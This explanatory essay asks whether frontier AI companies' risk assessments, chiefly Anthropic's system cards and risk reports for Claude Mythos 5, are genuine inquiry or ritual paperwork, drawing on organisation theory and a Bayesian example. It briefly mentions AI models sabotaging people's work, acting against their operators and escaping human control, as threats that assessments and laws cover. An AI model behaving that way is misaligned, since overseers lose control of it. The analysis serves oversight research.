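# Ritual and Genuine Inquiry in the Risk Assessments of Frontier AI Companies

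## What AI companies' risk assessments are and what they decide

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They write assessments of the risks their models pose, some before a model goes into use and some afterwards. These assessments mostly cover severe harms: help with chemical or biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, or a model acting against the wishes of the people running it. Executives draw on them when deciding whether staff or customers may use a model, and with what safeguards.

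A risk assessment may record an investigation whose outcome nobody knew in advance, or it may be a document that the company needs before it can proceed and would have written much the same way whatever the testers found. Because the wording may be identical in both cases, readers need to know something about how a company produces these documents and what depends on them to tell the two apart.

### The documents

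The most general of them is the safety framework, a published policy in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to some response if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and the research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts eleven companies that have since followed. In that first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), took effect in July 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not.

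A framework is based on threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by which route, and what it would take. One of Anthropic's threat models covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who use an AI model to make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon. Another covers a well-funded team that wants to develop a new weapon and, without AI, would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The choice of threat models determines what testers look for, so a route that nobody wrote down may not be tested.

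A capability test measures whether a model can do some part of what a threat model describes. It may be an automated set of tasks or an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet. Red-teamers try to make a model or its safeguards fail by any means they can think of, then report what they managed and how hard it was. When a company releases a model, it usually gathers all this into a system card, a long public document on that model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards.

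A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results alone do not establish this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that a model might undermine people's work on its own initiative. It was called a risk report because it estimated how large the risk was, rather than arguing that the risk had fallen to a level fixed beforehand. A safety case fails if it cannot show that the system is acceptably safe, but a risk report is complete even if its estimate is high, and somebody has to judge separately whether the estimate is too high. Anthropic's policy accordingly commits the company to explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

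### One model, from internal use to release

The example here is Anthropic because it publishes the most about its own procedures. This also makes its faults the easiest to find, and a company with fewer known faults may just have disclosed less.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, after its staff had used it extensively. The company's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains that this is the usual order for its frontier models. Some models stay internal. In August Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", apparently more powerful than Mythos, which it had no plan to release, according to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The decision to use a model internally is thus separate from the decision to release it. Under Anthropic's policy, internal use is approved by the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying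 the policy out. If Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed in public, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis. Under a newer rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

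The next step was testing, most of which the company did itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also lists outside testers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Testers worked with several snapshots from training, including one that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what a model can do. Some of the human trials were small. In one, seven PhD chemists had access to the model and three had only the internet.

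Anthropic's specialists then wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the papers went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision on how the new model changed the company's last published risk analysis. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passed the threshold for helping people with basic training, and treated it as though it did. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

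Anthropic had revised the wording of that second threshold two weeks earlier, on 26 May, to track the threat of concern better, it said. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the new wording is too narrow, because it covers only a model that substitutes for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways a model could help. An outsider cannot tell from the dates whether the company corrected a poor definition or moved a threshold that a model was about to cross. The second explanation seems somewhat less likely because Anthropic, despite finding the threshold uncrossed, said it was still concerned about the risk and added safeguards against it.

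The decision that depended on this work had more possible outcomes than releasing or withholding the model. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, programs that detect requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and either block them or pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic repeated the split with its next model, Claude Fable 5.1. The system card was public on the day of release. Anthropic later corrected several errors in it, most of them in figures and descriptions of tests. In one case, the executive summary rated the risk from misalignment as "low", while the chapter on the subject rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after the release. The mismatch was probably a drafting error, but it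 suggests that the exact word in the summary had little effect on the launch.

The company writes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier of its internal ones. Specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and make the final decisions on plans that depend on it. After they approve it, the report goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Both must also give their approval if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar risks anyway. At least 200 employees see the full text.

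Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. In other cases, the Trust may request a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi. Outsiders have reviewed earlier reports, as in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. Under the policy, this check does not cover outcomes.

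In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported. By then Mythos 5 had been out for two months. The document that covers the company's risks most broadly is therefore the one least connected to any particular release, while the system card is prepared to meet a launch date. This separation may be useful, since people can be frank more easily in a report that won't delay a release.

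### What the law requires

California and the European Union have made parts of this practice a legal duty. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance with the Act by other adequate means. The duties in the table below come mainly from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. The Next Web reported the fines the EU can impose and the start of enforcement in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

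| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models on the EU market that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; autonomous cyberattacks; serious crimes by an AI system acting alone; escape from human control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
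| Outside evaluators | The developer discloses whether any took part | Needed for each new frontier model unless it is "similarly safe or safer"; the Code recommends at least 20 business days of access |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
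| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | Since January 2026 | Since August 2026; signatories' duties began a year earlier |

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. A developer can be fined for breaching its own framework, so what the law enforces depends partly on what the company chose to promise. Anthropic has two frameworks. It says it uses the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 to comply with SB 53, and it describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, the source of the sign-off rules above, as voluntary.

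California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before releasing a model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as this report. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used internally, normally every three months. California does not approve models, and SB 53 sets no level of risk at which a company must withhold one. The European Commission has more power because it can evaluate a model itself and restrict its access to the market. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the California law but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

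### Ritual output and inquiry

A company can meet every one of these duties with either a ritual assessment or a genuine inquiry. A ritual assessment would have reached much the same conclusion, and led to the same action, whatever the facts were. A genuine inquiry is an assessment whose result is open at the start and could change what the company does. Most real assessments presumably fall somewhere between these two extremes, and one chapter of a report may be closer to genuine inquiry than another.

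Both definitions are hard to apply because they depend on what would have happened if the facts had been different, and a reader sees only one set of facts and one conclusion. If a model is harmless, honest investigators will write a reassuring report, and so will people who would have written one whatever they found.

It also helps to distinguish an assessment's conclusion from what the company does. The formal conclusion on Mythos 5 was that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but the company still changed how it released the model. Bowman and colleagues say that the drafting and reviews of their pilot report led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported changes in how the company trains its models, so the exercise was to some extent genuine inquiry. But Claude Opus 4, the model they mainly studied, had already been released, so the decision to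 release it could not have depended on the report's findings.

A risk assessment can become a ritual even when everyone involved acts in good faith. A tester might rerun last year's tests so that the results are comparable, and a writer might start from the previous report because its structure worked. The officer who signs the report might receive it two days before the launch and find nothing wrong with it. All three acted sensibly and honestly, but the assessment may still have had no chance of changing anything.

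Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing a model. Its framework calls for extra safeguards if the model gives novices "substantial" help with a certain dangerous biological task, but doesn't define "substantial". The safeguards would take two months to build and would get in the way of legitimate researchers. The company's biology team recruits forty people without laboratory training, gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and has experts grade the plans they write. The group with the model does better, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The plans also contain mistakes that most of the graders think would stop a novice, though one thinks a patient user would have got the model to correct them.

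Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025 senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people create bioweapons. The model was days from release.

In the imaginary company, the head of the biology team now has a paragraph to write. She can write that the model gives some help, but below the threshold, or that the team cannot rule the threshold out, which would mean a two-month delay. She could defend either statement, and neither would tell a reader whether the assessment was a ritual or a genuine inquiry. That depends on what the company would have done with a different result. Suppose the gap had been twice as wide. If the team would then have decided that written plans are a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory, and the company would have kept its launch date,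 the test with forty volunteers made no difference to the release.

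## How sincere safety work becomes paperwork

The trial with forty volunteers could make no difference even if everyone in the imaginary company is honest. Since the 1970s, organisation theorists have described several ways that competent people who care about their work end up producing documents that change nothing. They mostly studied schools, hospitals, oil companies and government agencies, so applying their ideas to frontier AI companies is reasoning by analogy. They also disagree about why this happens, and therefore about how to fix it.

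### Documents that make an organisation respectable

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that much of an organisation's formal structure, such as its departments, policies and procedures, exists because the surrounding society regards it as proper. The standard explanation was that this structure coordinates work, but researchers kept finding organisations whose staff often broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. A firm puts up No Smoking signs, for example, to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. It pays for economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads, because investors trust a plan that comes with them. If the plan fails, managers can point to the analyses as proof that they were prudent.

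These expected rules cause difficulties in practice because they are too general to fit every case, and because compliance takes time and money that the work also needs. An organisation that refuses the rules loses support. If its managers admit that the rules don't fit, they discredit the organisation, and if they promise reform, they concede that the present arrangements are bad. Meyer and Rowan describe decoupling as the solution, in which the organisation keeps its formal structure but lets the actual work depart from it. Managers state goals vaguely, as when hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", leave the work to professionals and stop collecting data on results.

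The gap lasts because of what Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence. Everyone assumes everyone else is doing the job properly, so checking would be a kind of insult. Organisations therefore keep inspection rare and ceremonial. Boards and government agencies go along with this because accepting credentials is easier than examining the work. Meyer and Rowan insist that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". People who believe in their organisation also try hard, out of sight, to make things turn out well.

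In the biology assessment, the undefined word "substantial" makes the goal vague, so the company can publish the same threshold for years while its managers decide each case on practical grounds. The executives leave the judgement to the head of the biology team because she is the expert. She assumes that they would act on a bad result, and neither side tests its assumption. Meyer and Rowan expected this to be most common where outsiders cannot easily evaluate the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but if no biological attack follows a model's release, nobody can tell whether the assessment was good or the company was lucky.

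Some gaps between policy and practice arise without any intent to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned.

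Outsiders have become less willing to take organisations on trust since Meyer and Rowan wrote, and they have usually responded by auditing them. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, examined the consequences in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot watch everything an organisation does, so they check the system by which it controls itself. They ask whether it has a procedure, whether somebody followed it and whether there is a record. Staff learn which activities leave a record and spend more time on those. The auditors then confirm that a system of control exists, and readers of the audit take this as reassurance about the work.

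Power later distinguished "riskwork", which deals with a danger, from "auditwork", which leaves a trail that others can check. *The artefacts of risk management* (Power, 2016) explains that one document can serve both purposes. A checklist helps a pilot during a flight, and an investigator may later use it to judge the pilot. Power noted that many studies suggest people put as much effort into building a defensible record as into dealing with the danger itself, which may increase the overall risk. The forms people use also direct their attention. Before the financial crisis, the usual reports on banking risk described each bank's solvency separately and gave much less prominence to the danger from banks' dealings with one another.

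An auditor at the imaginary company could confirm that the trial followed its protocol, that the graders were qualified and that the right officer signed. These findings wouldn't help anyone decide whether the mistakes in the plans would stop a novice. Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures has the same limit.

Stricter auditing can also close the gap between policy and practice but open one between practice and purpose. Bromley and Powell call this means–ends decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). The organisation does what its policy says, but the connection between those activities and their purpose is unclear. They expect such an organisation to grow more complex internally, reform itself perpetually, and often divert resources from its main goals.

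*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes a clear case at a development charity working in South-East Asia. Its head office in Britain introduced a count of "beneficiaries" across the whole organisation to reassure donors. The Asian office had been good at small projects designed for particular places, but it began repeating existing projects to add a few thousand people to the count. It also avoided advocacy because the beneficiaries were hard to count. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any sign that people's health improved. The director for Asia told the researchers that the work was a success "in the books" but a failure "for us".

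The imaginary company might answer its critics by recruiting eighty volunteers instead of forty and giving the graders a more detailed marking scheme. If marks for written plans poorly predict what novices can do in a laboratory, the company would be measuring the wrong thing more precisely. Outsiders would find this hard to criticise, because the company would have kept every promise in its framework.

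### Plans for what nobody knows how to do

The theories so far assume that somebody could do the real work if the organisation let them, but the sociologist Lee Clarke studied cases in which nobody could. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, he went to the port of Valdez and found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have plans for spills, but Clarke told an interviewee that they "read like fantasy documents". He later built his book *Mission Improbable* (1999) around the phrase.

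The industry's plans for oil spills were very exact. According to *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, which Clarke wrote during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the industry expected to recover over 60% of a 4,000-barrel spill by skimming 1,000 barrels from the water and collecting 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore. Clarke would call 20% a success, and he wrote that no response to a spill on open water had ever been successful. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in enclosed waters, where a clean-up can work, and applied them with little change to large ones. Government officials approved the plans without asking for realistic tests of the equipment.

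A central point in Clarke's account is that planners borrow from familiar problems. Electrical utilities repair storm damage all the time, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for natural disasters. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) considered its main contribution to be the idea that such documents turn uncertainty into acceptable risk. Managers start with a danger whose likelihood and remedy nobody knows, and finish with one that seems to have a known size and a procedure. No single group has to arrange this, because the plan comes out of the conflicting demands of companies, regulators, courts, consultants and protesters.

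Clarke is less clear about the harm fantasy documents do. Guillén complained that Clarke sometimes treats them as irrelevant to daily work and elsewhere says they make organisations less vigilant. Guillén suspected the second view was correct. Clarke and Perrow, writing about the abandoned Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, give a reason to agree with him. They say organisations use such plans to justify complex systems to themselves as well as to others. An organisation that has convinced itself has little reason to keep learning. Birkland (2009) argued in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that even the report written after a disaster may be a fantasy document. Officials often write down "lessons learned" to prove they have done something, and it is difficult to test whether anyone learned from the disaster.

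The biology team is in a similar position. Suppose nobody has measured how much a better written plan improves a novice's chances in a laboratory. The team knows how students do in supervised practical classes, so it applies that experience to unsupervised strangers who can consult an AI model at every step. The resulting paragraph includes a sample size and an average mark, so it looks like a measurement of the risk. Clarke's remedy is for organisations to admit what they cannot control. Here that would mean writing that the trial may not predict anything about real attempts. The executives could still release the model, but they would know they were guessing.

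Clarke does not think all planning is fantasy, and he describes disasters that realistic plans made less severe. But he does not explain why people who doubt a plan still want it finished. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) offers an explanation based on "enabling devices", documents that let work begin by clearing an obstacle such as a contractual requirement. An enabling device may describe the risk well, but it lets work begin even if it doesn't, as long as people believe somebody has dealt with the risk.

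Hutchinson and colleagues argue that when the symbolic side of such a document grows too large, it has four effects:

- *It becomes more speculative than functional.* The head of the biology team might write that staff will watch for misuse after the launch, although nobody has worked out how they would recognise it.
- *It makes assumptions seem more real by giving them a visible form.* Most of the graders guessed that the mistakes would stop a novice. Once this guess is a row in a table, an executive who never met the graders may take it for a finding.
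- *It meets people's need to solve a problem without their having to solve it.* Colleagues who were uneasy about the small sample feel better when the chapter has a paragraph on limitations, though the sample is the same size.
- *It becomes the thing that people manage.* In the last weeks before the launch, managers ask every morning whether the biology chapter is finished. They no longer ask whether the model helps novices.

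The last effect is probably the easiest to observe from inside a company, since it shows in meeting agendas. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how common any of the four is. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft, which an official inquiry condemned after a fatal fire in 2006, is a well-known example of the general fault. Carl Horsley, an intensive-care doctor, described a smaller one in the magazine HindSight (2017). He counted 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his own organisation. Of these, 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, including by the people who wrote them. Staff had often written them for outside agencies, and after an incident the organisation could say that it had a policy.

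### What people notice, say and try

An assessment can also narrow inside the team, before anyone thinks about an audience. The psychologist Karl Weick studied sensemaking, the process by which people decide together what an ambiguous event means. Looking back, Weick (2020) described his vocabulary as meant to focus on "meaning and collective action". In his account, people who meet something puzzling pick out a few cues and connect them in a story that fits what they have already done. Acting on that story changes what they see next. They stop searching when the story is plausible enough to let them carry on, usually before it is accurate.

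Weick did not consider this a defect. He liked to tell a story about soldiers lost in the Alps who used a map to find their way down, and later learned that it showed the Pyrenees. The map had calmed them and got them moving, and they could correct their course by looking at the mountains. A company that releases a model on a plausible but mistaken account gets much less correction, because it would very likely see a year without an attack even if the graders were wrong.

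Commitment makes a plausible story harder to give up. In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988), an article about the chemical disaster at Bhopal, Weick argued that when people freely and publicly make a choice that is hard to reverse, they look for reasons that justify it. Those reasons affect what they notice. For example, operators who have announced that a gauge is broken will be slow to consider that its reading might be right.

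Suppose managers at the imaginary company have already given customers a release date. The view of most graders explains the results and allows the release to go ahead on time, so the team treats the one grader's disagreement as an oddity to explain. The team might have treated that objection as the most interesting result of the trial if it had come before anyone set a date. If the team explains away a slightly larger oddity with each new model, it is moving towards what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

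*Organizational Learning* (1978), by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, focuses more on what people notice but do not say. It distinguishes single-loop learning, in which people correct an error without changing their goals and assumptions, from double-loop learning, in which they question those goals and assumptions too. A thermostat does the first when it turns on the heating because a room has fallen below the set temperature. The biology team would be doing the same if it recruited more volunteers or replaced an unreliable grader. Double-loop learning would involve asking whether written plans are worth grading, or why the company fixes the launch date before the test.

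Argyris and Schön thought double-loop learning was rare because of habits that people do not see in themselves. Most people say they value openness, but under pressure they try to stay in control, avoid losing and avoid upsetting anyone. In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), Argyris described a large corporation where at least five plant managers and marketing staff knew that a product was a failure six years before top management dropped it, with losses of more than $100 million. They had reported the problem, but middle managers, who knew how enthusiastic their superiors were about the product, passed the bad news up in small, softened doses.

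This kind of silence is hard to break because nobody discusses the ambiguity or mentions that it is off limits. People send an ambiguous message and act as though it were clear. For example, the head of the biology team may believe that the executives will not accept a delay, so she writes that the evidence "does not clearly exceed" the threshold. The executives read this as good news and never have to decide whether to delay, though they might have agreed to it if she had asked.

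James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) contrasts exploitation, which means refining what an organisation already does, with exploration, which means trying things whose value nobody knows yet. Both draw on the same limited staff time and budget. Exploitation produces benefits soon and fairly reliably, while exploration takes longer and often produces none. An organisation that learns from its results will therefore keep moving resources to exploitation, and each improvement in a familiar method makes an unfamiliar one look worse by comparison.

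March added a simulation to show that an organisation can also lose variety by teaching its members too quickly. The model describes reality as a set of features, each either +1 or −1. Each member has a belief about every feature (+1, −1 or no opinion), and so does a code that represents the organisation's accepted wisdom. In each round, members who disagree with the code about a feature adopt its belief with a certain probability. The code shifts towards the majority belief among members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its own. When members learn from the code quickly, everyone soon agrees, but their shared beliefs are less accurate on average than if they had learned slowly. This happens because members give up their unusual beliefs before the code can pick up the correct ones.

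With three weeks left, the biology team can repeat its standard trial and be sure of a chapter, or it can investigate a route to a weapon that its threat model leaves out and perhaps have nothing to report. Almost any manager would choose the trial, and would choose it again for the next model. A new colleague with a different idea of how novices learn might be useful for a few months, until the team has trained her to run the standard trial.

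### Legitimacy, attention or defensive habit

These accounts overlap, but they imply different advice for the imaginary company. Meyer and Rowan would look at whom the document has to satisfy. If the search for legitimacy is the cause, the remedy lies largely with outsiders. Customers, investors and regulators would have to stop treating the existence of an assessment, or its reassuring tone, as a sign of responsibility. A regulator might, for example, accept "we could not determine this" without penalising the company. Extra inspection might help less than expected, since organisations tend to turn inspection into ceremony.

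On March's account, if people are repeating old tests because new ones take too much time, the company needs to reserve staff and money for work that may produce nothing, and to keep some people off launch work. A new compulsory report then does harm even if it is good, because the people who write it would otherwise be exploring. Timing also matters on Weick's account, because a team can consider an awkward result more easily before the company has committed itself in public.

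Argyris and Schön would expect both reforms to disappoint, because a team with plenty of time and no outside audience can still soften its findings to spare a chief executive. Argyris and Schön would have the staff and the executives examine how they talk to each other and say openly what each has assumed about the other. This is slow, and it depends on powerful people being willing to hear that others have been shielding them from unwelcome findings.

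The theorists would also disagree about the effect of publication. If the search for legitimacy is the cause, private reports should be franker than public ones because their writers have fewer people to reassure. Defensive habit, however, starts in private conversation, so if that is the cause, publication may help by letting outside readers ask the question that everyone inside avoids.

Somebody with enough access could find out which cause matters most in a given company. At Anthropic, for instance, they could compare the full risk reports that employees see with the published versions. If legitimacy were the main problem, the full text should be noticeably less confident than the public one, though employees are an audience too. If attention were the main problem, the same dangers would be missing from both versions and from everyone's private notes, because nobody had thought of them.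 If defensive habit were the main problem, both versions would leave out worries that staff would mention in confidential interviews. The three causes can easily act together, but one simple step would help a little with all of them. Before the trial, the head of the biology team could ask the executives which result would make them delay the launch.

### The case for ritual

Paperwork is useful, although the theories make it easy to despise. A repeated test lets a company compare this year's model with last year's. With a template, a tired author is less likely to forget to state the sample size, and the engineers who build the safeguards can learn from a standard chapter what the biologists are worried about. Power has doubts about audit, but he agrees that well-designed checklists save lives in cockpits and operating theatres, where the people who use them also make the decisions. Meyer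 and Rowan declined to say whether decoupled organisations do more harm than good overall, but they thought the shared show of confidence in such organisations might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts.

Ramoglou and colleagues go further and defend going through the motions when a required practice is foolish, because adopting it only on paper protects an organisation's real work. The development charity got into trouble because its Asian office took the count of beneficiaries seriously. They argue that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting only ceremonial compliance, and that the damage comes when somebody takes the practice seriously. A biology team could similarly run a weak but compulsory test in an afternoon and spend the rest of the month on a better one. This may well be the right thing to do, but the compulsory test gives an outsider little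 reassurance, because a team that does nothing else would show the same test.

A different defence concerns promises that an organisation makes before it can keep them. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a gap between a company's words and its actions on social responsibility can stimulate improvement. Their later article, *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), examines why this may or may not happen. It starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some statements are acts. Announcing a policy is an act even if the company never follows the policy. What happens next depends on whether employees, critics and the company's own managers take the announcement up, and the speaker cannot control that.

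Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard in international finance for managing the environmental and social risks of large projects. They followed the narratives through which a standard passes from formal adoption to collective acceptance, as firms and their observers come to share an idea of what it means. On this view, a bank that joined for appearances might gradually become committed.

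According to *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), managers who talk mainly to persuade themselves attract attention and scrutiny from their employees at first. But if they keep talking the same way and practice doesn't change, tensions build and employees disengage. For the talk to change practice, employees would need room to contest it.

When practice moves back towards a formal rule, sociologists call it recoupling, and it isn't always welcome. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that teachers had been free to ignore. The teachers lost their settled sense of how to do their jobs, and the school fell into turmoil. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a happier case, at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency officially adopted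 a new budgeting method but kept budgeting the old way. To keep up appearances, it had to hire people who understood the new method. They believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it.

A frontier AI company that employs biosecurity specialists to make its framework credible may find that they insist that the company follow it. The safety staff who warned Dario Amodei about Claude 3.7 Sonnet could point to a published policy, whatever Anthropic's reasons for publishing it. California's fines now make the promises in such policies more binding, but they also give a company's lawyers a good reason to leave a word like "substantial" undefined.

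## Whether a reassuring report carries information

A reassuring chapter from the biology team should ease a reader's mind only if the team would probably have written something different about a dangerous model. When this condition fails, the result may be what Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call "probative blindness", in which safety activities provide unwarranted assurance. Evidence is probative if it helps to prove something, and people with this kind of blindness fail to see how little theirs proves. Rae and Alexander found examples in past accidents and in daily safety work, and they hoped that describing the phenomenon would help people judge their current safety activities.

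The safety engineer Bishop (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, summed up an earlier talk by John McDermid on the subject as being about people "ignoring or not seeking contrary evidence". Ignoring evidence and not seeking it are separate faults. The biology team would ignore contrary evidence if it left the dissenting grader's view out of the chapter. It would fail to seek such evidence if it never checked whether the model could help a patient user correct the mistakes in a plan. An outsider with access to the team's files could discover that the grader's view had been left out, but would find no record of a test that nobody thought of.

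Safety engineers have proposed several causes. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance, and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries.

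White (2014), who had written a number of safety cases, agreed in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that the writer sets out to argue that the system is safe. But White asked whether that counts as confirmation bias, since nobody would begin without expecting to succeed. This is a fair point, because an engineer can hope for a certain answer and still run a test that might give a different one. Hawkins's method accordingly keeps the safety case but has its writers look for ways the system may be unsafe.

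Expert opinion can also provide more assurance than is justified. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, asked whether using experts, and combining the views of several, makes a risk estimate more accurate or only more convincing. They concluded that combining views helps, but that experts plausibly deserve special trust only on local causes that they understand well. A microbiologist can probably tell whether one step in a written plan would fail. But there is very little past experience for judging whether a determined stranger would eventually get past that step with an AI model's help.

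Rae and Alexander also discuss a review of eight studies that compared experts' risk estimates with lay people's. None of the studies measured whether the experts were right, but the experts often disagreed with one another, which Rae and Alexander take as a strong hint that they were not accurate. The one biology grader's disagreement with the others is therefore evidence about the panel's accuracy as well as about the model.

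### How far a report should change a reader's mind

A ritual assessment lacks the property that philosophers call sensitivity. Enoch and Spectre, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, call a belief sensitive if, roughly, the person would not have held it had it been false. Seeing a red table is normally a good reason to believe that it is red, but not if the table would have looked red whatever its colour. Sensitivity is all or nothing, whereas most assessments would catch some dangerous models and miss others. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can handle these intermediate cases.

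All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks, before the trial, that there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, meaning that it helps novices enough to cross the company's threshold. The odds that it is unsafe are then 1 to 9. When a reassuring report arrives, the reader revises the odds like this:

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of reassurance if the model is unsafe ÷ chance of reassurance if it is safe)

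Suppose a genuine inquiry produces a reassuring report for 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A reassuring report then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. If the odds were 1 to 9 before the report, they fall to roughly 1 to 43, which is a probability of 2.3%. A ritual assessment might produce a reassuring report for 99% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones. The odds are then multiplied by 0.96, so the reader should be almost as worried as before.

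| How the company produced the report | Reassures if the model is safe | Reassures if the model is unsafe | Chance that the model is unsafe after a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry, with one trial | 95% | 20% | 2.3% |
| Inquiry, with up to three trials, where one pass is enough | over 99.9% | 48.8% | 5.1% |
| Ritual | 99% | 95% | 9.6% |

In the middle row, the team uses the same trial as the inquiry but may run it up to three times. An unsafe model has an 80% chance of failing each trial, so it has a 51.2% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of failing all three, and otherwise passes at least once. Even if every trial is honest and competent, the option to repeat it makes a pass much less reassuring. A reader who knew that the model had failed twice before passing should be far less reassured still, and should put the chance that it is unsafe at about 86%.

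The calculation assumes that the three trials are independent. Trials that share a fault, such as a marking scheme that overlooks a certain kind of help, tend to give the same wrong answer, so passing a second trial adds little evidence beyond passing the first.

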